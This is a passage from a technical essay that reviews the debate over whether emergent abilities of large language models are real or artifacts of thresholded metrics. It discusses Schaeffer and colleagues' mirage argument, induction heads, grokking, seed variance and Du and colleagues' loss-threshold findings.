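Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong digit. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* defends partial credit with the example of 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But if each digit is one token, edit distance rates 978 as highly as 376. A model could improve on this metric by learning how many digits an answer should have, or which final digit is likely, before it could add. The result therefore shows that the outputs gradually approached the right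 answers, but not that the models were gradually learning to add.

### The BIG-Bench results

Other model families with reported jumps were private in 2023, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results from BIG-Bench. They reasoned that a jump reflecting a new ability should appear under any reasonable metric for that task and model family, while jumps caused by the metric should cluster in a few metrics.

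"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" searched for jumps using the emergence score, which divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical change in score between adjacent model sizes. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. The cases of emergence that Jason Wei had labelled by hand fell under four metrics, with more than 92% under two, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

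The emergence score can miss an obvious jump. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. They report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, a cutoff that the published description of the meta-analysis doesn't state, and they suggest that values from 20 to 100 could also count. Their own example falls below even the cutoff of 20. Four models that improved in equal steps would score 3, so with few models the score does little to distinguish a jump from steady progress. The hand-labelled cases are better evidence here because they don't depend on the formula.

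The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. Comparing metrics on the same task avoids this problem, and Schaeffer and colleagues did so for Google's LaMDA, whose outputs were public. When they used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, because a fourth, on Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under either metric.

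A continuous metric does not always produce smooth results. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that thresholds on MMLU remain under the Brier score, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that training runs differing only in their random seed still form separate clusters under a continuous error score.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps may be due to chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families in BIG-Bench, and put the number of combinations at around a million. The product is closer to 88,000, but that is still enough for some jumps to appear by chance, particularly on small tests. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined closely, a test of logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about 3 percentage points.

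### Jumps made to order in vision models

If a metric can produce a jump, researchers should be able to produce one on tasks where nobody had reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues chose image tasks for this reason.

In one experiment, researchers trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow middle layer and then try to rebuild it, on small photographs from the CIFAR100 dataset. As the middle layer got wider, the average squared error fell smoothly. The researchers then defined a metric that counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the share of images reconstructed stayed near zero and then rose steeply as the networks grew.

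In two other experiments, networks classified handwritten digits and Transformers classified characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly, but the curve became sharp when a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. If a classifier's accuracy on single images rose from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of groups of ten it got entirely right would rise from about 0.6% to 11% to 60%.

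These experiments prove that the choice of metric can make gradual progress look like a jump. But a real change in a language model could give the same curve, so the experiments cannot prove that any particular jump came from the metric.

### How far the formula can be trusted

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but say the formula still matches the reported jumps qualitatively. The assumption matters less than it seems to. Even if the tokens aren't independent, a model that samples its answer token by token has a chance of writing one particular answer exactly equal to the product of each token's probability given the correct tokens before it.

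The main simplification is using the same p for every position and every question, which they also acknowledge in their appendix is false. Suppose a model is certain of half the questions and has p = 0.4 on the rest. Its average p is 0.7, which would give an accuracy of 0.7^5, or 17%. Its actual accuracy is just over 50%, because it gets the easy half right. Variation between questions raises accuracy above p^L when the average p is low, which tends to make the rise in accuracy less steep.

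This makes the match between formula and data harder to interpret. If real questions vary in difficulty, p^L overstates how steep the curve should be, and an observed curve as steep as p^L would need further explanation. To settle this, we would need to compare the accuracy predicted from token probabilities numerically with the observed accuracy. Berti and colleagues fairly criticize Schaeffer and colleagues for claiming only a qualitative match, without error bounds or statistical tests.

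### What Wei and colleagues had already found

Before 2023, Wei and colleagues had already written that scoring long answers by exact match might make small, compounding improvements look like emergence. They checked this on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's performance appeared to jump, three that required the model to write an answer and three that required it to choose one. Exact match or accuracy stayed near random for models up to about 27 billion parameters.

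They reasoned in advance that if cross-entropy was also flat for these small models, the models were not improving, but if it was falling, the models were improving in a way that the usual metrics missed. Cross-entropy fell on all six tasks.

One detail of this check complicates the metric-artifact argument. On the three tasks with written answers, cross-entropy loss began to improve faster at the scale where exact match began to rise. A thresholded metric would exaggerate this bend in the loss curve but can't have caused it.

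On the multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probability of the correct option rose with scale, but so did that of the incorrect options. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1. This change can improve a model's scores without making its answers more accurate. Suppose one model puts 0.99 on one of two options at random, and another puts 0.5 on each. Both are right half the time, but the first has an average log loss of 2.31 and a Brier score of 0.98, while the second has 0.69 and 0.50, and lower is better on both measures.

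Some of the progress that continuous metrics show below a threshold may therefore come from less extreme predictions rather than greater skill, and this could apply to LaMDA's Brier scores too. The gap between correct and incorrect options is a better measure of skill. On these tasks, the averages for correct and incorrect options moved apart at a certain scale, and accuracy rose substantially there. Smooth improvement in cross-entropy is thus weaker evidence of a smoothly growing ability than it first appears.

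Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit for written answers, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in an output with those in a reference text. On three tasks the jump remained under every metric they tried. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this in their appendix. In their simulations, a small increase in the error rate per token makes BLEU and ROUGE fall steeply, so these metrics can also make gradual progress look like a jump. BLEU can even give zero to a three-word answer identical to the reference, because by default it looks for matching runs of up to four words. But their reply doesn't cover BLEURT, a trained model that scores similarity, which Wei and colleagues also used.

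Wei and colleagues concluded that metrics without partial credit are "at best an incomplete explanation" of emergent abilities. They also wrote that the cross-entropy curves did not explain why the usual scores jumped.

### When only the whole answer counts

Some critics accept the mathematics but deny that it makes the jumps unreal. According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei argued that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Someone who uses a model to add up an invoice can't use a total with four correct digits out of five.

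The point is stronger for longer tasks. Imagine a program of 200 tokens that fails if any one of them is wrong. With p = 0.97, a model would write it correctly about 0.2% of the time, and with p = 0.997 about 55% of the time. A developer would see a tool that never works become one that often does, and would be right. (Real programs are more forgiving, since there are many ways to write the same one.)

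Barak makes a similar case about reasoning, where a model must get a chain of steps right and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. He therefore argues that some emergent abilities are real even though each step improves gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues partly allow for this. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds. They also say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some earlier claims appear to be mirages. The evidence supports this more careful position rather than the one Schaeffer took in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), where he said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

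Even when users care about whole answers, a forecaster can measure per-token accuracy. If p follows a steady trend in small models and the answer has a known length L, the forecaster can extend the trend and raise the result to the power L to predict accuracy on whole answers. In the table above, the two smaller models would be enough to predict the two larger ones. Koyejo holds that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for", and this may well be true for tasks like arithmetic.

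For most tasks nobody has such a formula. Barak points out that we often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before any model has solved it. He argues that even an exact forecast of a model's loss might not tell us which tasks it will solve that a model trained on a tenth of the compute can't. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that abilities remain unpredictable in this sense, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In their language-model experiments, they scored existing models, including ones large enough to succeed, and didn't use small models alone to predict the size at which a larger one would succeed.

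## Do any abilities appear abruptly whatever the metric?

If a jump comes only from a thresholded metric, it should disappear when researchers score the same models by loss or another continuous metric. Several experiments have found changes that stay abrupt under such metrics, mostly in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Some compare trained models of different sizes, which tests for emergence with scale. Others follow a single model through training, where a sudden change may not be emergence with scale, because models of every size could go through it.

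### Training runs that succeed or fail

Scaling curves are usually based on one training run per model size. Changing the random seed changes the initial parameters and the order of the training data, and on some tasks this leads to very different results. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers at Harvard trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the number of layers (depth) and the number of attention heads per layer (width) separately, and trained each size from 200 seeds. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

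At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of runs scoring above 20% generally rose gradually with size, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common outcome jumped, because at some size the successful group became the larger one. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have seen a jump.

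Suppose the chance of a successful run at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which could fall between any two neighboring sizes. In 41% of cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

The Harvard group found such a decline in a counting task, where average accuracy fell over a range of widths before rising again. The successful runs improved throughout, so the average fell because runs were less likely to succeed.

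To rule out a metric artifact, the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous error score. For each sum, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the sums. They chose the worst token because errors are rare, and averaging over the whole answer would hide them. Under this score, the runs still formed two groups.

Highly successful runs did appear suddenly once the adding models had three layers, or two heads per layer. In the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed on longer sequences, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. The researchers call the size at which successful runs first appear the minimum capacity for the skill. This size was well below the one at which most runs succeeded, so a curve with one run per size can make a skill seem to need a much larger model than it does.

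They also tried a version of the experiment that took less compute, using real language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 versions of the smaller model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or more. The larger model consistently scored around chance or better. The smaller model's log-likelihoods on MMLU also formed separate clusters, while its loss on the training text formed a single cluster.

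A model that lacked only knowledge would still get about 25% by guessing, so the models near zero had failed to learn the answer format. The clusters therefore mainly separate models that had learned to give a valid answer, a much simpler skill than passing an exam, from models that had not. The original Qwen models had already learned to answer multiple-choice questions, so the experiment tests relearning.

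In a grammar task, small Transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main one. Only the second rule gives the right question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." With three layers, the 80 runs averaged around 70% on such sentences. With six, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The deeper models applied a rule more consistently, but in some runs it was the wrong rule.

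### Induction heads

The best-documented abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads during training. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. It works with a head in an earlier layer that copies into each token some information about the token before it. The induction head uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier A, and then copies it.

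Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training at Anthropic for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats until the models had seen about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the total loss curve has a small bump during it. A difference between two losses is a continuous metric, so a scoring threshold can't have produced this change.

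The effect shows up in the opening of *Harry Potter*. During the change, models got better at completing the name "Dursley" when it recurred. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models also removed much of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers had as few as 15 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) and removed no heads. They acknowledge that some other change could have produced both the induction heads and the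 in-context learning.

Induction heads are also weak evidence for emergence with scale. Models of very different sizes formed them at about the same point in training and ended with about the same in-context learning score, 0.4 nats. A plot of the trained models' scores against size would show a step between one layer and two, and little change after that.

Later work on artificial tasks explains some of the timing. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that loss fell suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%, as induction heads formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified Transformer and found that the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length.

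A network's behaviour can change abruptly even if each of its parts changes gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a controlled experiment in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in behaviour.

### Grokking and quiet features

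Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and solving new cases. The standard example is a small network that learns modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. Accuracy on the training examples soon becomes almost perfect, while accuracy on unseen examples stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. The loss on unseen examples falls just as sharply, so the jump does not result from using accuracy as the metric.

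Barez and colleagues recount how Nanda and colleagues worked out the method such a network ends up using, which relies on trigonometric identities, and then measured how much of it was present in earlier checkpoints. The method had grown gradually throughout the plateau, alongside the memorised answers. Performance on unseen examples jumped when the general method was complete and further training had removed the memorised answers.

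Grokking is therefore abrupt in both accuracy and loss but gradual by a measure taken inside the network. An experiment can show that a change is abrupt in everything the model outputs, but not that it is abrupt under every possible metric, because someone may later find an internal quantity that changes smoothly.

It is unclear how far findings about grokking apply to large language models. In the usual experiments, a network trains repeatedly on a small dataset, and the results depend on settings such as weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. Researchers can also cause or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial parameters. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to large-scale pretraining.

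Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, found a similar plateau without memorisation. They trained Transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, binary multiplication and finding the shortest path through a network of points. Each model saw its training data at most once. For each compute budget, they searched for the best model size and training settings, and recorded the lowest loss on new examples.

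On six of the ten tasks, the loss barely improved or fell slowly over a wide range of compute, then dropped quickly to nearly zero. This result is more relevant to emergence with scale than grokking is, because both model size and data varied and the measure was loss. Whether a plateau appeared also depended on the task's difficulty. When the task was to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, the loss plateaued only for sequences longer than 8 numbers.

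Naidu and colleagues then examined the models with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given quantity from a network's internal activity. In addition problems, the probes could detect carries, the 1s that pass from one column to the next, in the early columns before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues call such information a "quiet feature" because the model contains it but doesn't yet predict much better.

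They also erased the carry information from models that added 16-bit numbers. The loss rose from almost zero to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Because these models had already mastered addition, the test shows that a finished model needs the carry, but not that learning the carry caused the earlier drop in loss. Erasing another quiet feature, the next digit of the first number, had no effect at 16 bits but raised the loss to 0.79 at 32 bits.

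Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim a comparable transition in ordinary language. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. At each checkpoint they had the model write text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Partway through training, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of invented words peaked and then fell sharply, and correct words became more evenly spaced, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

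Hong and Hong argue that several measures changing together can't be an artifact of the metric. But all of these measures depend on an all-or-nothing judgement of whether a word is correct, and a smooth loss with a steep rise in correct words is what we would expect from such an artifact. The study is therefore weak evidence for phase transitions, and it is no evidence about scale because Hong and Hong trained only one size of model.

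### A task that needs a minimum depth

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, proves that a Transformer needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow a chain of D steps and give the answer directly. For example, if a text states that a = 3, b = a and c = b, finding c takes three steps. Chains of 5 to 13 steps need at least three layers, and a chain of 14 needs at least four.

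The proof uses a simplified model of attention, in which one position in the text can draw on another only if the two already share some information, and then takes in everything stored there. To reach the end of the chain, the last position must collect every link on the way. Each layer can at most triple the number of links that position has collected, which is why the logarithm is to base 3. Real networks may need more layers, because the proof ignores limits on how much a position can store.

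Muşat also trained networks with one to eight layers, and later steps of a chain needed more layers. But the networks learned only when training rewarded every intermediate step as well as the final answer. Without rewards for every intermediate step, all runs failed on three-step chains, regardless of the network's depth. In a 24-layer network, an induction head appeared abruptly after 450 passes through the data, and the heads for later steps then formed on top of it.

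The proof shows that some abilities require a minimum size under any metric, and Muşat calls it a "very strong counterargument" to the claim that emergence is a mirage. But Schaeffer and colleagues had not denied that such abilities could exist, and the bound is too low to explain the jumps they examined. By the formula alone, 20 layers would be enough for a chain of 1.7 billion steps. A model that writes out its intermediate steps could also need fewer layers, because it wouldn't have to follow the whole chain at once.

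### Many small jumps in a smooth loss

Total loss can fall smoothly even if individual skills change abruptly, as long as there are many such changes and each is small. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea. It assumes that predicting text depends on many separate skills, called quanta, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and the share of predictions that need the k-th skill follows a power law, proportional to k^−(α+1).

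If a network has learned the first n skills, its remaining excess loss comes from the predictions that need the others. Adding up their shares gives a total proportional to n^(−α), so

L_n ≈ a + C·n^(−α)

where a is the loss on predictions whose skill the network has, and C is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N. The excess loss then falls as N^(−α), the same form as the scaling laws that researchers have measured.

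Each jump would be far too small to see in the total, as with Ganguli and colleagues' three-digit sums. Michaud and colleagues measured α = 0.083 for a family of language models, and at that value only about one prediction in 22,000 needs the thousandth skill.

They confirmed that the mechanism can work by training small networks on a mixture of 500 subtasks. Each subtask asked whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even, and some were much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different scale for each, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

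Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in the Pythia models, a public family with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. This makes the theory hard to test, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one run at each size.

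The model can also be tested on how loss depends on data. If the exponent for parameters is α, the model predicts an exponent of α/(α+1) for data, which is always smaller. Kaplan and colleagues found a parameter exponent of 0.076, which gives 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. The 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues gives 0.25, against a measured 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same kind of error for training time and proposes a "Domino" model in which the exponents for parameters and training time are equal, though neither model fully explains scaling.

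### Skills that must work together

Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, but they cite a theory by Arora and Goyal that starts from the fact that many tasks need several skills at once. On such tasks, performance can rise steeply even though each skill improves steadily, as with Son and colleagues' multi-step questions. In some cases the rise is still steep under a continuous metric.

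Suppose a question with four options depends on five facts. A model that has learned all five gives the right option a probability of 1, so its loss is zero. A model that hasn't learned all five divides its probability evenly among the options, so its loss is 1.39.

| Share of facts the model knows | Questions for which it knows all five | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1.34 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.15 |
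| 90% | 59% | 0.57 |
| 97% | 86% | 0.20 |

The first 20-point gain in knowledge lowers the loss by 0.19, and the next lowers it by 0.59. The task itself causes this steepness, and only a separate test of each fact would show the steady progress.

This result depends on the model guessing evenly among the options whenever it lacks a fact. If the probability it gave the right option were instead the product of five steadily improving probabilities, the logarithm would turn that product into a sum, and the loss would fall early and steadily, as the metric-artifact argument implies. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) links emergence to percolation, in which separate clusters suddenly join into one as connections are added, but its account is purely theoretical.

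### Evidence from larger models

Of these changes, the experiments above traced only induction heads through the pretraining of large language models. Because of the cost, the Harvard group did not repeat full pretraining of a large model from many seeds. However, van der Wal and colleagues found in a 2025 study, cited by Barez and colleagues, that language models generally acquired abilities at similar stages of training across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. This is evidence that chance plays a smaller role than the small addition models suggest, at least for the abilities they tested.

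Some abrupt changes occur in models trained on natural language rather than on puzzles. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes a study of models that learn by filling in missing words. During a sharp fall in loss, attention heads came to specialise in grammatical relations, and scores on a grammar test improved afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the specialised heads, the improvement came later. The survey also covers a 2026 method called POLCA, which groups training examples whose losses change together. It finds groups that a model learns abruptly with no visible sign in the total loss.

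These results show that not every abrupt change is an artifact of the metric, but they are only weak evidence about the particular jumps that Wei and colleagues catalogued. A Transformer trained only on addition can have a plateau in its loss even if GPT-3, which learned arithmetic from ordinary text, had none. To settle whether a given ability appears abruptly, researchers would need to train several models at each of many sizes around the claimed threshold and score them with a continuous metric. That is affordable for models with a few million parameters, but not for those with hundreds of billions.

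## Does emergence depend on a model's size or on its training loss?

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, ran part of the experiment that could settle whether abilities appear abruptly, using models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plots performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. It defines an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it.

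One reason for the change is that size had become a poor guide to performance, since LLaMA beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU. Compute has a similar problem, because Gopher and Chinchilla used similar amounts but reached different losses.

Models with equal pretraining loss do not necessarily have equal abilities, though. The loss is an average over every document in the corpus, so two models with the same average could be good at different things. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are.

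### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy roughly every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer, Transformer design and mixture of text, which had four English tokens for every Chinese one. They were tested on six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese.

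The table gives the rank correlation between loss and score for the three long runs. A value of −1 means that a lower loss always went with a higher score.

| Kind of task | English test | Correlation | Chinese test | Correlation | Start of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.996 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | From the beginning |
| Commonsense | HellaSwag | −0.996 | ClozeT | −0.986 | From the beginning |
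| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | C3 | −0.988 | From the beginning |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | From the beginning |
| Exams | MMLU | −0.804 | C-Eval | −0.831 | Loss of about 2.2 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | Loss of about 2.2 |

When the researchers plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve for each task, whereas plotting against compute gave separate curves on most tasks. Models from the 28 shorter runs also largely fell on common curves. This matters because a copy saved halfway through a long run isn't equivalent to a finished short run, whose training settings suit its length.

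Two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, gave similar results. Du and colleagues read losses and scores for four sizes of LLaMA off the plots in Meta's paper, and most points followed one trend. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA early in training, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that Meta had smoothed its curves, which would distort the early points most, but they could not check. The Pythia models' scores also followed a single curve against loss on each of six tasks.

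Michaud and colleagues' theory of discrete skills offers a possible explanation. If every model learns skills in order of how often the training text requires them, its loss depends on how many it has learned, so models with equal loss have the same skills whatever their size. Because the order depends on the text, the theory also suggests that the relation between loss and skills would differ on a different corpus.

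### The threshold near 2.2

On the two exams and the two sets of maths problems, all three long runs stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. MMLU accuracy, for example, stayed around 25% until that point, then rose as the loss fell further. Berti and colleagues describe this as an abrupt improvement, but the original paper says that performance "gradually climbs", which suggests a bend in the curve at the threshold rather than a jump.

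The evidence for the bend comes almost entirely from these three runs. The 28 shorter runs all scored close to chance on the four tasks. Neither public model family could provide evidence, because the largest Pythia scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints. Du and colleagues found similar bends on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, but again in their own three models.

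They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct option, to check whether the bend came from thresholded metrics. Both showed a bend at about the same loss as accuracy did.

The Brier score had already been falling before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not hidden progress, because the score also falls when a model's guesses merely become less extreme. On four-option questions, a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75 without having learned anything about the questions. They therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and no model achieved one before its loss reached the threshold.

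The probability a model assigns to the correct option is the cleaner test, because it isn't affected by how extreme the model's guesses are. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, a model that ignores the questions gives the correct option an average probability of exactly 25%.

Du and colleagues use the same reasoning against Schaeffer and colleagues, who had made LaMDA's jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. The argument depends on their suspicion that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. If so, guessing would give between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks concerned, and only the largest LaMDA did better than that.

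Their own check also has a gap, because they scored GSM8K and its Chinese translation only by exact match on the final answer, which takes several steps to reach. The metric-artifact argument applies best to this kind of test, so the flat stretch on the maths problems could still come from the scoring.

### Turning a loss threshold into a size threshold

A threshold in loss implies one in size. Call the threshold η. Du and colleagues write performance, with chance set to zero, as

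performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss and f rises as L falls. With a fixed amount of text, the loss depends on the number of parameters N through the scaling law L(N) = L_inf + (N/c)^(−a). Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the smallest model that reaches the threshold:

N* = c · (η − L_inf)^(−1/a)

Models smaller than N* score at chance, and larger ones do better. A plot of score against parameter count would therefore show the pattern Wei and colleagues described, even though performance depends only on the loss.

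Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured L_inf as 1.69, c as about 47 million and a as 0.34. With these constants, if η is 2.2, for example, the bracket is 0.51. Raising it to the power −1/0.34 gives 7.2, so N* is about 340 million parameters.

That answer assumes unlimited training text. With D training tokens, the DeepMind formula raises the loss floor by 410.7/D^0.28, so a model needs more parameters to get under the threshold.

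| Training tokens | Loss of an infinitely large model | Smallest model that reaches 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.03 | 8.9 billion parameters |
| 300 billion | 1.94 | 2.5 billion parameters |
| 1 trillion | 1.87 | 1.2 billion parameters |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 0.34 billion parameters |

The same loss threshold corresponds to model sizes that differ by a factor of 26. This is one reason thresholds in the 2022 catalogue moved so much when developers began to train smaller models on more text. No model would reach a loss of 2.2 with less than about 24 billion training tokens. Size still matters in this account, because a model with fewer than 340 million parameters would never reach that loss, however much text it was trained on.

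The conversion is sensitive to the threshold. With a trillion tokens, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 would raise the minimum size from 1.2 to 3.5 billion parameters. The floor is also uncertain. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to separate samples of training runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely.

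### One corpus and one tokenizer

The table also combines a threshold from one corpus with constants from another, so its sizes are only illustrative. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to the Zhipu team's text and tokenizer. Suppose their tokenizer splits a passage into 250 tokens and a model has an average loss of 2.2 on them, or 550 nats in total. If another tokenizer split the passage into 275 tokens, a model that predicted it equally well would have an average loss of 2.0. A more repetitive corpus would also lower the average without making the model more capable.

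Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing models on a public set of texts and correcting for vocabulary size. It is simpler to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses this measure on held-out text and reports that models of different sizes, with different strategies for expanding their training data, fall on a single curve.

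That supports the finding about equal loss, but it doesn't test the threshold. Because its small and medium models scored near chance on GSM8K, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* instead measured how well they predicted the reference solutions. This measure kept tracking the loss even where accuracy was near zero. Some of that progress may be in the wording of solutions rather than the arithmetic, but the result is another reason to doubt that nothing improves on GSM8K before the threshold.

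### Why would four tasks share a threshold?

University exams and school maths problems both become possible at the same loss, which Du and colleagues call surprising. They suggest that the four tasks with thresholds are harder than the other eight. That could explain why the four have thresholds, but not why the thresholds fall at the same loss.

The coincidence is smaller than it looks. GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, so there are two kinds of task rather than four independent ones. The correlations in the first table also cast doubt on a common threshold. If scores only fluctuate around chance over part of the range, their order there is random and the correlation weakens, as it does for MMLU. But GSM8K has a correlation of −0.975, about the same as RACE, which has no flat stretch at all. Since both figures come from the same saved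 models, GSM8K scores had probably begun to creep up earlier than MMLU scores. (Tied scores near zero could account for some of the difference.)

The two exams might share a threshold because of their format. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that a lettered multiple-choice question requires a model to find the right answer and then match it to its letter, a step called symbol binding. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) found that models differ greatly in this skill. A model that knew the answers but could not bind them to letters would score at chance on both exams. But RACE has a similar format, and scores on it rose from the beginning, so format can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

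Work on artificial tasks gives some support for loss thresholds in general, but also shows that one task can have several. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small Transformers on interleaved number sequences, each with its own label. When a sequence resumed after an interruption, the model had to use the label to identify the sequence and then continue it. Under a continuous error measure, the models learned to continue sequences long before they learned to use the labels. Each ability appeared at about the same held-out loss across four model sizes, except in the "tiny" model. They also found a similar gap between learning the first and second words of a translation in copies of OLMo, a public language model, saved during training.

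### Equal loss and unequal abilities

The claim that equal loss means equal ability has held up well when researchers keep the training text fixed and test recall or simple reasoning. Lourie and colleagues compared two Transformer designs, which differ in where they rescale the network's activity, at sizes up to 134 million parameters. When ability was plotted against loss, both designs fell on the same curves. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) even found that Llama models performed much like Mamba, which isn't a Transformer. Lourie and colleagues stress that the relation breaks when the training data changes.

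But they had to choose tasks on which very small models show some ability, such as the easy version of the ARC science questions. They could not include tasks like GSM8K, where a threshold might appear and where the relation fails in other work.

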